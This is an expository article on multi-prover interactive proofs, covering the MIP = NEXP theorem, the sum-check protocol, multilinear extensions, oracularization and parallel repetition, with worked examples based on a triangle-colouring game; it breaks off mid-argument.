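# Multi-prover interactive proofs and cross-checking provers who cannot communicate

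## What it means to question provers who cannot communicate

A multi-prover interactive proof is a way of checking a claim by questioning two or more parties, called provers, who cannot talk to one another during the questioning. The provers have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier, who questions them, is trustworthy but has little computing power. The subject belongs to computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

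*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced the model and compared it to a police interrogation. Two suspects have prepared a joint alibi, and the interrogator puts them in separate rooms and asks each of them questions that neither could foresee. If their accounts still agree, the interrogator has a reason to believe them that a single suspect could not have provided. *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser) gives a similar example in which Scotland Yard suspects two innocent people of a bank robbery. They are better able to convince the police of their innocence if they tell matching stories from separate rooms.

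### The verifier, the provers and the two ways to go wrong

The verifier is an algorithm that can toss coins and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. It sends the provers questions, reads their answers, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Its coin tosses are private, so each prover learns only what the questions it receives reveal about them. The provers have unlimited computing time.

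Completeness and soundness error measure how well such a procedure works. Completeness means that honest provers get a true statement accepted, with certainty or at least with high probability. The soundness error is the highest probability with which cheating provers can get a false statement accepted. Ben-Or and colleagues asked for acceptance with probability at least 2/3 when the statement is true and at most 1/3 when it is false. Apon's course notes, *Lecture 26*, use 1 and 1/2. The choice hardly matters, because the verifier can repeat the procedure. If each run uses fresh random questions and has a soundness error of 1/2, the probability that a false statement passes twenty successive runs is below one in a million.

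Ben-Or and colleagues also proved two results that simplify what follows. Any proof with many provers has an equivalent with two, and any two-prover proof has an equivalent in which the verifier accepts every true statement with certainty.

### Four classes of problems

Complexity theorists group yes-or-no problems into classes to describe how much a verifier can check. Four of these classes matter here, and each contains the one before it.

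NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have a short solution that a computer can check quickly. One example is 3-colouring. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges), and the problem is to decide whether every vertex can be painted in one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Finding such a colouring may be very hard, but checking one only requires looking at each edge once. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give Sudoku as an everyday example. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can also find solutions quickly for every problem in NP, and it was still open in late November 2026.

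PSPACE holds the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem involves a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The first player tries to make the formula true, the second tries to make it false, and the problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win. A computer can try every line of play, reusing the same memory each time. But a written-out winning strategy would need a reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent, and nobody knows a general way to compress that into a short solution.

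NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Apon's example is a formula far too long to write down but described by a small circuit. Given the number of a clause (a short condition on three variables), the circuit outputs that clause. With 100-bit clause numbers, the formula has 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, about 10³⁰. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all, and a polynomial-time verifier could not even read the solution. Babai, Fortnow and Lund point out in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that NEXP is known, without any unproven assumption, to be larger than NP and to contain problems that no polynomial-time algorithm solves.

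RE is the class of problems whose yes-answers a program can eventually confirm, with no limit on how long that takes. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program ever stops. Running the program will eventually confirm that it stops, if it does, but waiting can never confirm that it will run forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm decides every case.

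A verifier with one prover can check exactly the problems in PSPACE. With several isolated provers, it can check a class of problems called MIP, which equals NEXP. If the provers share quantum entanglement, a physical link that correlates measurements on separated particles without carrying messages, the class is called MIP\*. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *MIP\* = RE* that this class equals RE.

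### What isolation allows and what it forbids

Before the questioning starts, the provers may coordinate without restriction. They know the claim and the verifier's program, including the probability of every possible question. They can agree on how to reply in every case, and they can share an infinite string of random bits, which Ben-Or and colleagues model as a tape that all provers can read.

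Once the questioning starts, no prover can send a message to another or see what passes between another prover and the verifier. Babai and colleagues put this as a condition on functions: each prover's message depends only on the claim and on the conversation which that prover has itself had so far. Suppose the verifier sends question *s* to the first prover and *t* to the second, and let *r* be the random string they agreed on. Then the answers have the form

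a = f(r, s) and b = g(r, t).

Isolation means only that the question *t* does not occur in the first formula, nor *s* in the second. The answers can still be correlated, since both provers can read the same bit of *r* and repeat it. A prover can also make guesses about the other's question. If the verifier always picks neighbouring vertices, a prover who receives one vertex can infer roughly where the other lies, and may use that.

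Babai and colleagues mention one loophole, in which a prover deliberately answers late so that the delay in the verifier's next message carries information to the other prover. Their definition excludes this because a prover's answers depend only on the text of the messages. A verifier can also prevent it by sending every message on a schedule fixed in advance.

### Where the model came from

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or and Avi Wigderson, at the Hebrew University, and Shafi Goldwasser and Joe Kilian, at MIT, wanted zero-knowledge proofs for use in cryptography. These proofs convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had already shown that every NP statement has such a proof with a single prover if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be. Nobody had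 proved that any function is one-way, and nobody has since; a proof would settle P versus NP. The known candidates were few and almost all from number theory, and if someone found fast ways to reverse them, the result would lose its use in cryptography. There was also strong evidence that a single prover could not give perfect zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP. Perfect zero-knowledge proofs hide the secret even from a verifier with unlimited computing power.

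So the four changed the model, replacing the unproven assumption with a physical separation between two provers. They imagined a bank customer with two cards instead of one, and a cash machine that keeps the cards from communicating once both are inside. They left open whether two provers could establish more than a single prover could. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), Babai recounted the months in which the answer arrived and still called the model "somewhat esoteric".

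### Games and their value

The simplest proofs of this kind take one round of questions and answers. In a two-prover one-round game, the verifier draws a pair of questions (*s*, *t*) from a known probability distribution π, sends *s* to the first prover and *t* to the second, receives answers *a* and *b*, and applies a fixed rule *V* that gives 1 if both provers win and 0 if both lose. The value of the game is the highest winning probability the provers can reach with the resources they share. If they share only a plan and random bits agreed on beforehand, this is called the classical value.

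A game becomes a proof when the verifier builds it from a claim so that the provers can always win if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the value of the game is the soundness error.

Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, note that provers can reach the classical value without any randomness. The argument is an average. Suppose the provers draw the string *r* with probability p(r). Once *r* is fixed, each prover follows a fixed table of answers, and the two win with some probability w(r). Their overall chance is

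W = Σ p(r) · w(r),

a weighted average of the numbers w(r), and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So at least one string does as well as W or better. The provers can write that string into their plan and throw the dice away. Coins that a prover tosses in private change nothing, since the prover could have tossed them beforehand and counted them as part of *r*. The classical value is therefore the best that any pair of fixed tables can do:

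value = max over f, g of Σ π(s, t) · V(f(s), g(t) | s, t).

Random bits still matter to honest provers with something to hide. In the 1988 zero-knowledge proof they keep the secret from the verifier.

### Two provers and a triangle

Two provers claim that they can colour the vertices of a triangle, labelled 0, 1 and 2, red or blue so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. The claim is false. Cleve and colleagues analyse the game in which a verifier tests this claim, both for the triangle and for every longer cycle with an odd number of vertices.

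The verifier picks one of six question pairs, each with probability 1/6. In three of them, both provers get the same vertex and must answer with the same colour. In the other three, the first prover gets vertex *s*, the second gets *s* + 1 (or 0 if *s* is 2), and they must answer with different colours. Suppose both provers answer from the same table, in which 0 is red, 1 is blue and 2 is red.

| First prover gets | Second prover gets | Colours must | Answers | Result |
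|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | match | red, red | win |
| 1 | 1 | match | blue, blue | win |
| 2 | 2 | match | red, red | win |
| 0 | 1 | differ | red, blue | win |
| 1 | 2 | differ | blue, red | win |
| 2 | 0 | differ | red, red | lose |

They win five times out of six, which is the best isolated provers can do. By the averaging argument, we only need to consider fixed tables. To win on all six question pairs, the two tables would have to be identical, because three of the pairs ask both provers about the same vertex. The other three pairs would require that single table to give different colours to 0 and 1, to 1 and 2, and to 2 and 0. This is impossible with two colours, because if 1 differs from 0 and 2 differs from 1, then 2 has the same colour as 0. Every pair of tables therefore loses on at least one of the six question pairs, so the value is exactly 5/6.

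A parity argument shows that the number of lost tests is always odd. Write red as 0 and blue as 1, so that "match" means the two answers have an even sum and "differ" means they have an odd one. Each entry in each table is used in exactly two of the six tests, so the six sums add up to an even number. Winning every test would require three odd sums and three even ones, which add up to an odd number. Each lost test changes the parity of one sum, so an odd number of tests must be lost. Each prover has eight possible tables, so there are 64 pairs. Of these, 12 win five tests, 40 win three, and 12 win one.

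For each question pair, two of the twelve best strategy pairs lose on that question pair and win on all the others. The provers can therefore roll a shared die beforehand to choose the question pair on which they will lose. This does not raise their chance of winning above 5/6, but it gives them that chance on every question pair, so the verifier gains nothing by asking some questions more often than others.

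If one prover sees both questions, it can always win without using a colouring, by answering "red, red" when the vertices are the same and "red, blue" when they are different. Asking a single prover the two questions one after the other does not help, because it knows both by the time it gives its second answer. Over 26 rounds, played in sequence with fresh questions, isolated provers have less than a 1% chance of passing every round, while a prover who sees both questions always passes.

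The verifier needs both kinds of question. If it asked only about neighbouring vertices, the provers could pass by having the first always say red and the second always say blue. If it asked only about the same vertex, both could always say red. The same-vertex questions force the provers to answer from one common table, and the neighbour questions test whether that table is a valid colouring.

For a cycle of *n* vertices, with *n* odd, the same reasoning gives a value of 1 − 1/(2n). With 101 vertices, the provers can win on 201 of the 202 question pairs. The verifier does barely more work, since it still asks for two colours, but its chance of asking the one bad pair is only about half a percent. If the solution were as long as those in NEXP, cheating provers could confine the fault to one place among 2¹⁰⁰, and these simple spot checks would in practice never find it. To catch such a fault,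 the verifier has to require the solution in a form where a single error affects a large share of the possible questions.

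## Why two isolated provers can prove any NEXP statement

In January 1990, Babai and colleagues proved that MIP = NEXP. Their theorem shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check any NEXP statement by questioning two isolated provers, and that no number of isolated provers lets it check statements outside NEXP.

### Nothing outside NEXP

Fortnow and colleagues established the upper bound in 1988 by showing that every problem with a multi-prover interactive proof is in NEXP. The verifier has only polynomial time, so its messages are short, and each prover can face at most exponentially many situations. A prover's strategy can therefore be written as a table with one reply for each situation. Given a table for every prover, a machine with exponential time can run through all the verifier's possible coin tosses and count how often the verifier would accept. Some set of tables makes the verifier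 accept most of the time exactly when the claim is true. The tables are thus an exponentially long solution that the machine can check, which puts the problem in NEXP.

With one prover, a machine with polynomial memory can work out the prover's best reply at each point of the conversation separately, reusing the memory as in the formula game described earlier. This method fails for two isolated provers, because each must give the same reply to a question whatever the other prover receives. In the triangle game, a machine that chose the best replies for each question pair separately would find a win on all six pairs, although the game's true value is 5/6.

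### A formula too long to write out

The lower bound starts from the problem described earlier, in which a small circuit describes an exponentially long formula. A scaled-up version of the Cook–Levin theorem shows that every NEXP problem can take this form. We can write the run of the machine that checks the solution as a grid, with one row for each time step and one column for each memory cell. Each cell depends only on a few cells in the row above, so short conditions on neighbouring cells can express that the run is correct and ends in acceptance. The grid is exponentially large, but the conditions follow the same pattern everywhere, so a small circuit can produce any one of them from its number.

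If each variable's name has *s* bits, a solution is a table A that gives 0 or 1 for each of the 2ˢ names. Assume for now that the provers have written this table in a book they can no longer change, and that the verifier can look up any entry. The verifier can then check any clause with three look-ups. But if the claim is false, the best table may violate only one clause, and random checks will almost certainly miss it, as with the long odd cycles.

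### Spreading one wrong entry over the table

The remedy is to write the table as a polynomial over a finite field. The simplest finite field consists of the numbers 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with addition and multiplication wrapping round at p as hours do on a clock. A polynomial is multilinear if no variable in it has a power higher than one. For every table A there is exactly one multilinear polynomial Ã that agrees with A wherever all the variables are 0 or 1. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, gives the general formula, which for two variables is

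Ã(x₁, x₂) = A(0,0)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + A(0,1)(1 − x₁)x₂ + A(1,0)x₁(1 − x₂) + A(1,1)x₁x₂.

Each of the four products equals 1 at its own corner and 0 at the other three, so the four entries of A determine all p² values of Ã.

For the triangle, we name the vertices 00, 01 and 10, give the unused name 11 the entry 0, and write red as 0 and blue as 1. The colouring red, blue, red gives Ã = (1 − x₁)x₂. Repainting vertex 10 blue adds x₁(1 − x₂). With p = 5, the arrows below mark the values that this repainting changes.

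| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| x₁ = 2 | 0 → 2 | 4 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 3 | 1 → 0 |
| x₁ = 3 | 0 → 3 | 3 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| x₁ = 4 | 0 → 4 | 2 | 4 → 0 | 1 → 3 | 3 → 1 |

Changing one of the four table entries changes 16 of the extension's 25 values. With p = 101, it would change 98% of the values. More generally, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree *d* agree on at most a fraction d/p of all points. For tables whose entries have 100-bit names and a field of about a million elements, the extensions of any two different tables agree on at most one point in ten thousand.

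The verifier therefore requires a book that lists the values of Ã at every point of the field. This requirement alone does not catch a cheating prover, because the verifier has no correct table to compare the book with, and none exists if the claim is false. The verifier must still check whether the book's table satisfies every clause.

### From every clause to one sum

The verifier next turns each clause into a number. The clause "x or y or not z" fails only if x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1, so the product (1 − x)(1 − y)z is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The verifier multiplies this product by an expression, derived from the circuit, that is 1 if the clause occurs in the formula and 0 if it does not. Translating the circuit gate by gate could give a polynomial of enormous degree, so Babai and colleagues use extra variables to record the steps of the computation and check each step with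 a short condition. The result is a polynomial g of modest degree in *m* variables. It is 0 on all 2ᵐ strings of bits exactly when the table satisfies the formula.

The original proof works with ordinary integers. There one can square all the values of g and add them up, because a sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. In a finite field this fails: modulo 5, five violated clauses add up to 0. Babai and colleagues avoid this with random weights. Number the bit strings 0, 1, 2 and so on, draw a random field element α, and form

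g(0) + g(1)α + g(2)α² + g(3)α³ + …

If every clause holds, the sum is 0 for every α. If any clause fails, the sum is a non-zero polynomial in α of degree below 2ᵐ, so fewer than 2ᵐ values of α make it 0. In a field with more than 2ᵐ⁺¹ elements, a random α therefore reveals the failure with probability above 1/2, and each doubling of the field size halves the chance of missing it. The verifier can still compute in such a field because each element takes only a little more than *m* bits to write down.

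For the triangle, the condition on an edge with colours c and c′ is 1 − (c − c′)² = 0. The colouring red, blue, red gives the values 0, 0 and 1 for the three edges, so the weighted sum is α², which is zero only when α = 0.

The provers might also write something other than 0 or 1 in the table. Modulo 3, the "colours" 0, 1 and 2 satisfy all three edge conditions, because (2 − 0)² = 4, which reduces to 1. Babai and colleagues therefore add the condition A(b)(A(b) − 1) = 0 for every name *b*, which holds only if every entry is 0 or 1.

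### Checking the sum

The sum has 2ᵐ terms, too many for the verifier to add up, so it uses the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented in December 1989. Let h be the polynomial whose sum the prover claims to know. In each round, the prover sums over all the remaining variables except one, X, and sends the resulting polynomial in X. The verifier checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the current claim. It then replaces X with a random field element, and the polynomial's value there becomes the new claim, about a sum with one fewer variable. After m rounds no variables are left, and the verifier computes h once at the random point it has drawn.

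The colouring is again red, blue, red, and the edges are numbered 00, 01 and 10 so that only edge 10 fails. Working modulo 101 and leaving out the weights, h(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂), and the true sum is 1. A cheating prover claims that the sum is 0.

- In the first round the true polynomial is X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The prover needs 0, so it has to send something else, such as 2X − 1. The verifier draws 7. The new claim is 13, and the truth is 7.
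- In the second round the true polynomial is 7(1 − X), whose two values add up to 7. The prover needs 13 and sends 13(1 − X). The verifier draws 20. The new claim is 13 · (−19), which is 56 modulo 101.
- The verifier computes h(7, 20) = 7 · (−19), which is 69 modulo 101, and rejects.

The prover escapes detection only if the verifier draws a number at which the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree in at most *d* places, so the overall chance of escape is at most md/p. This is 2/101 in the example and negligible in a field with more than 2ᵐ⁺¹ elements.

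To compute h at the end, the verifier needs the value of Ã at three random points, one for each variable of a clause. These are its only look-ups during the sum-check.

### Testing the table

This reasoning assumes that the book contains a multilinear polynomial. Dishonest provers could fill it with anything, so the verifier in Babai and colleagues' protocol tests it before the sum-check begins. In the 5 × 5 table above, each row and column changes by a constant step modulo 5, both before and after the repainting. Similarly, a function of any number of variables is multilinear if its values along every line parallel to an axis form a linear function. The verifier picks random lines in each axis direction, looks up random points on each, and rejects if the values on any line do not fit a linear function.

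The test cannot detect a handful of altered values, but it does not need to, because the sum-check reads the book only at random points, which will almost never be the altered ones. If the book agrees with a multilinear function almost everywhere, the argument applies to that function, and its values at the corners are the assignment being tested.

The hard part of the proof is showing that a book which is nearly linear along most lines must be close to a single multilinear function. Babai and colleagues build that function one dimension at a time, but small errors could accumulate over a hundred dimensions. To rule this out, they consider the region where the book differs from the multilinear function. Two different linear functions on a line agree at no more than one point, so a line on which the book is nearly linear lies either almost entirely inside this region or almost entirely outside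 it. Few lines can therefore cross the region's border. But many lines cross the border of any region that fills at most half of the space, unless it is tiny, so this region must be tiny.

The bound they obtain is explicit. Let ε be the fraction of bad lines in each direction, δ the fraction of points by which a line may miss being linear before it counts as bad, and N the number of values each of the *s* variables can take. If ε, δ and 1/N are small enough, the book departs from a multilinear function on at most a fraction

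3s²(ε + δ + 1/N)

of its points. For *s* = 100, setting all three to 10⁻⁹ gives less than one point in ten thousand. To establish this with about 99% confidence, the verifier needs some 2.5 × 10²¹ look-ups. That is nothing beside the 10⁹⁰⁰ entries in the book, and it grows only polynomially with *s*, but nobody could carry it out. The theorem concerns how the work grows, and others soon found cheaper tests.

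### What the second prover does

In an interactive proof, the verifier can only ask questions and has no book to consult, so a lone prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions. In the sum-check example, the false claim had become 56 by the end, but the verifier computed 69. If h depends on table values that the prover supplies at that point, when it already knows every random number, the prover can choose values that make h equal 56 without ever having fixed a table.

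A second prover that receives only one question cannot adapt its answer to anything else, so its replies amount to a fixed table. This is the basis of the 1988 finding by Fortnow and colleagues that isolated provers can establish exactly those claims that a verifier can check by looking up a few entries in such a table.

Their own simulation used many provers. For each look-up, the verifier puts the same question to *n* fresh provers, chosen at random from a much larger number, and rejects unless they all give the same answer. The table consists of the majority answers of all the provers. A false answer is accepted only if all *n* provers come from the minority, which has probability at most (2/3)ⁿ. Babai and colleagues combined this idea with a method of Ben-Or and colleagues that needs only two provers. The verifier conducts the entire proof with the first prover, including all *q* look-ups.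 It then picks one of the *q* look-up questions at random, puts it to the second prover, and rejects if the answers differ.

If the first prover always answers as the second would, the verifier has in effect read a fixed table. If the first prover departs from that table on any of its *q* questions, the verifier sends that question to the second prover with probability at least 1/*q* and sees the mismatch. In the triangle game, the first prover receives an edge and colours both ends, and the second receives one of those ends, so *q* = 2. Any table gives the same colour to both ends of at least one of the three edges. On that edge the first prover has to change one colour, and the verifier asks the second prover about that vertex half the time. The provers lose with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the value is again 5/6.

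Suppose *q* = 10 and the verifier would almost certainly reject the false claim if it read the answers from a fixed table. To pass, the first prover then has to depart from the table at least once in nearly every run, so the provers pass a run with probability at most about 9/10. They pass *k* runs with probability at most about 0.9ᵏ, which is 35% for ten runs, 4% for thirty and just under 1% for forty-four. Thaler assumes only that the verifier rejects a fixed table two times in three. The provers can then stick to the table whenever it would pass, so the verifier may catch them in as few as 2/3 × 1/10 = 1/15 of the runs. Thirty runs still reduce their chance of passing to about 13%.

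Babai and colleagues point out that this calculation holds even if the provers may talk to each other between runs. Each run uses fresh coin tosses, and the bound of about 9/10 applies to any strategies, including ones the provers have just agreed on. The provers need to be isolated only from a run's first question to its last answer.

The repetition adds a lot of work, since *q* can easily be in the hundreds in implementations. Thaler describes a protocol that avoids it. At the end of the sum-check, the first prover states the table's value at one random point. The second prover receives a random line through that point and must give the table's values along the whole line as a polynomial in one variable. It cannot tell which point on the line the first prover used, so it cannot tailor its answer to that point. The verifier also uses this answer to test whether the table is close to a low-degree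 polynomial.

Adding more provers would not enlarge the class of provable statements. A single table can hold the replies of a hundred isolated provers, indexed by which prover the verifier is addressing and what that prover has heard so far. Two provers can then replace this table in the way just described.

### Where one prover stops

The sum-check protocol itself needs no second prover. If the formula is short enough for the verifier to read, and the claim is about how many assignments satisfy it, the verifier can compute the final value of h without help, and a prover gains nothing by adapting its answers. Adi Shamir extended this approach to every problem in PSPACE, the largest class for which a single prover can convince the verifier. For NEXP, the final value depends on a table that only the provers know. Thaler observes that an adaptive prover can prove less, contrary to what one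 might expect, because freedom to adapt helps a cheating prover and so leaves the verifier with fewer claims it can safely accept.

When Babai and colleagues wrote, most theorists believed that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, but no one had proved it. The verifier's coin tosses, however, provably make isolated provers more powerful. If the verifier tosses no coins, the provers can predict every question, so the full transcript would serve as a short solution, and the verifier could check only problems in NP, which is provably smaller than NEXP.

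Honest provers also have to agree on one solution, because a NEXP problem may have many, and the verifier would reject a true claim if each prover worked from a different one. They can choose the first solution in alphabetical order, but finding it may take more computational power than NEXP provides. Babai and colleagues left open whether less powerful provers would be enough.

### From 1988 to 1990

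When Ben-Or and colleagues introduced the model in 1988, the evidence suggested it was weak. Fortnow and colleagues had shown that, if all parties could consult a certain black box, several provers could not even prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Babai wrote that after this result it took courage to try anything harder. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail that several provers can prove the value of the permanent, a function of a matrix that resembles the determinant but is far harder to compute.

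Nisan's method did not carry over to a world with such a black box, so people wondered whether the second prover was necessary. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had a single-prover version by 11 December and announced it two days later. By Babai's estimate, at least a dozen people then raced to extend it to PSPACE. Shamir succeeded first, on 26 December. The twenty-page manuscript on NEXP went out on 17 January 1990. The same ideas, scaled down from NEXP to NP, led within about two years to the PCP theorem, according to which a verifier can check a suitably written proof by reading only a constant number of its bits.

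### Fitting the questions into one round

The proof so far takes many rounds, because the sum-check draws its random numbers one at a time. A prover that received them all at once could cheat. In the example above, a prover that knows the verifier will draw 7 can open with 71X + 15. The values at 0 and 1 are 15 and 86, which add up to 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so the polynomial passes the check. At X = 7 it also has the true value, 7, so the prover can answer truthfully from then on and pass every remaining check.

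The second prover can prevent this too. *Oracularization and Two-Prover One-Round Interactive Proofs against Nonlocal Strategies* (Ito, Kobayashi and Matsumoto, 2008) describes how Cai, Condon and Lipton did it for PSPACE. The verifier sends the first prover the questions for all *r* rounds at once. It sends the second prover only the questions up to a randomly chosen round, and the provers' answers must agree up to that round. The second prover has not seen the later questions, so the first prover risks a mismatch if it uses them to choose its earlier answers. In the example, the second prover might have to supply the opening polynomial without having seen the 7.

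*Lecture 9* (Kopparty and Park, 2017) starts from a proof system for NEXP that has no rounds. A polynomial in one variable that is 0 at both Y = 0 and Y = 1 must be a multiple of Y² − Y. Similarly, a polynomial in many variables that is 0 on all bit strings is a sum of multiples of the expressions Yᵢ² − Yᵢ. The provers add the multipliers to the book as further tables. The verifier tests that every table is close to a polynomial of low degree, then checks at one random point that the polynomial equals this sum. The verifier's coin tosses determine all the look-ups in advance, so it can send all of them to the first prover at once and one of them to the second.

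Complexity theorists call this use of a second prover oracularization, because the first prover has to behave like an oracle, a fixed table that anyone can consult. *Succinct Perfect Zero-knowledge for MIP* (2025) applies it to games between entangled provers, where an "oracle player" receives both questions and an "isolated player" receives one.

Cheating provers are likely to pass one round of this kind, since the verifier catches them only about once in *q* attempts. According to Ito and colleagues, the 1988 and 1990 results together already implied a one-round proof for all of NEXP, but with a soundness error that approaches 1 as the claims get longer. Uriel Feige reduced the error to a constant below 1. Feige and László Lovász then made it exponentially small, still with two provers and one round.

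## Lowering the chance of being fooled by asking many questions at once

A one-round proof that catches cheating provers only about once in *q* attempts is of little use unless the verifier repeats it. In sequential repetition, the verifier waits for the answers to one round before sending fresh questions for the next. The provers' chances of winning each round multiply, so they win all *n* rounds with probability at most vⁿ, where *v* is the value of the game.

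Sequential repetition turns a one-round proof into one with *n* rounds. Parallel repetition keeps a single round. The verifier draws *n* independent question pairs, sends each prover all *n* of its questions at once, and accepts only if the provers win every copy of the game. Many proofs that a problem is hard to solve even approximately start from a one-round game with a small value, so complexity theorists wanted to know how fast parallel repetition lowers the value.

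The provers can always play each copy separately and win with probability vⁿ. Each prover sees all its questions before answering any, so they may be able to do better. A prover cannot see the other prover's questions, but it can use its own question in copy 2 to choose its answer in copy 1. Researchers first conjectured that this freedom never helps. Lance Fortnow found a counterexample in 1989, and Uriel Feige found a more striking one in 1991.

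### A game that is no harder to win twice

In Feige's game, the verifier sends each prover a random bit, and each prover answers by naming one of the two provers and a bit. The provers win if both name the same prover and the bit that prover received. The named prover knows this bit, but the other has to guess it.

The game's value is 1/2. The provers can reach it by always naming the first prover and having the second guess the first's bit. To prove that they cannot do better, it is enough to check fixed tables of answers. If either prover names the same prover whatever its question, one of the two always has to guess a bit it cannot see, so they win at most half the time. Otherwise, each prover names itself on one of its two questions and its partner on the other, so the two name the same prover on only two of the four question pairs and again win at most half the time.

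Now suppose the verifier plays two copies in parallel. The first prover receives the bits x₁ and x₂, and the second receives y₁ and y₂. Feige's strategy, as Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Guess your neighbor's input*, describe it, amounts to these answers:

| | First prover's answer | Second prover's answer | They win if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | first prover, x₁ | first prover, y₂ | x₁ = y₂ |
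| Copy 2 | second prover, x₁ | second prover, y₂ | x₁ = y₂ |

Each prover guesses once, and both guesses are right under the same condition, so the provers win both copies half the time and otherwise lose both. They cannot do better, because winning both copies requires winning the first, which they can do at most half the time. Two copies are therefore as easy to win as one. If the copies were played one after the other, their chance of winning both would be 1/4.

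If the provers group 2m copies into pairs, they win all of them with probability 1/2ᵐ, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that no strategy does better. With twenty copies they win about once in a thousand attempts, compared with once in a million for twenty sequential rounds. Three copies have a value of 5/16, which Schmidt and colleagues confirmed by a computer search through all tables. The best strategy for three copies wins the first two less often than Feige's does, but whenever it wins those two, it also wins the third.

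### How fast the value has to fall

Feige's game still becomes exponentially harder to win, at half the ideal rate. In the 1990s Ran Raz proved that exponential decay holds for every two-prover game whose value is below 1. Write the value as 1 − ε, and let *s* be the combined length of the two provers' answers in bits. For ε up to 1/2, Raz's theorem bounds the value of *n* parallel copies by

(1 − εᶜ)^(Ω(n/s)),

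where Ω(n/s) means at least some positive constant times n/s. Raz's proof gives c = 32. Holenstein, in *Parallel Repetition*, simplified the proof and brought *c* down to 3, with an explicit bound:

value of *n* copies ≤ (1 − ε³/6000)^(n/s).

For the triangle game, ε is 1/6 and *s* is 2, so the formula guarantees a value below 1% only after about twelve million parallel copies, whereas 26 sequential rounds are enough. Holenstein did not try to optimise the constant 6000, and a different argument, given below, shows that 67 parallel copies are enough.

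The bound weakens as the answers get longer. In *Error Reduction by Parallel Repetition*, Feige and Verbitsky showed that some such dependence is unavoidable, because no fixed number of parallel copies lowers the error from one constant to another in every game. They constructed games with value at most 3/4 in which provers with N possible answers can still win all of about log N / log log N parallel copies with probability at least 1/8.

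Anup Rao removed this dependence for an important class of games in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*. In a projection game, once the verifier has the first prover's answer, at most one answer from the second prover is acceptable. The proofs in the previous section have this form, because the second prover has to repeat one of the first prover's answers. Rao's bound for projection games is

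(1 − ε²)^(Ω(n)).

If ε is 1/100, halving the value takes on the order of ten thousand copies by this bound, whatever the length of the answers. With Holenstein's exponent, the number would be a million times the answer length.

A verifier can also change the game before repeating it. *Parallel Repetition From Fortification* (Moshkovitz) gives a simple transformation after which the value falls as vⁿ, apart from an additive error that can be made as small as desired. Repetition also offers some protection if the provers exchange a few bits, and *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (Suruga, 2026) determines how many bits per copy they must exchange to end the exponential decay.

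### Why the provers cannot link many copies

The probability of winning every copy is the chance of winning one copy, times the chance of winning a second given that the provers won the first, and so on. In Feige's strategy the second factor is 1. But Holenstein's proof shows that after the provers have won any small set of copies, there is always another copy that they win with probability only slightly above *v*.

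Suppose the provers win *m* particular copies with probability *p*. Learning that they won gives us only limited information about the questions in the remaining copies. We can measure the change in each copy by the statistical distance between the old and new distributions of its question pair, which ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for complete change. Because the verifier drew the pairs independently, the squares of these distances add up to at most log₂(1/p). If *p* is one in a thousand, this sum is at most 10. With 100,000 remaining copies, the average distance is then at most 0.01, so the questions in a typical remaining copy have almost the same distribution as in a fresh game.

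This is not yet enough, because the provers also see their questions in all the other copies. The proof therefore proceeds by contradiction. If the provers won some remaining copy *j* with probability well above *v*, two provers playing a single game could pretend that it is copy *j*. They would invent questions for the other copies, distributed as those questions would be if the *m* copies had been won, and then answer as the *n*-copy strategy prescribes for copy *j*. They would win the single game with probability above *v*, which is impossible. So the provers cannot win copy *j* with such a high probability, provided that two isolated provers can invent matching questions.

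To do this, they use their shared random bits to draw a common record. The record contains all the questions and answers of the *m* copies they are supposed to have won. For every other copy, a shared coin decides whether the record contains the first prover's question or the second's. Each prover then fills in its own missing questions in private. At most one question is missing from any copy, so the two provers' private draws do not have to match. The record has to include the answers in the won copies because winning depends on both provers' answers. This is why the answer length appears in the bound.

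The remaining difficulty is that the correct distribution for the record may depend on both questions in copy *j*, and each prover knows only one of them. Suppose both questions in every copy contain the same random bit, and the strategy wins copy 1 only if the sum of all these bits is even. The record then has to agree with the bit in copy *j*. Both provers know that bit here, but in general they calculate slightly different distributions for the record.

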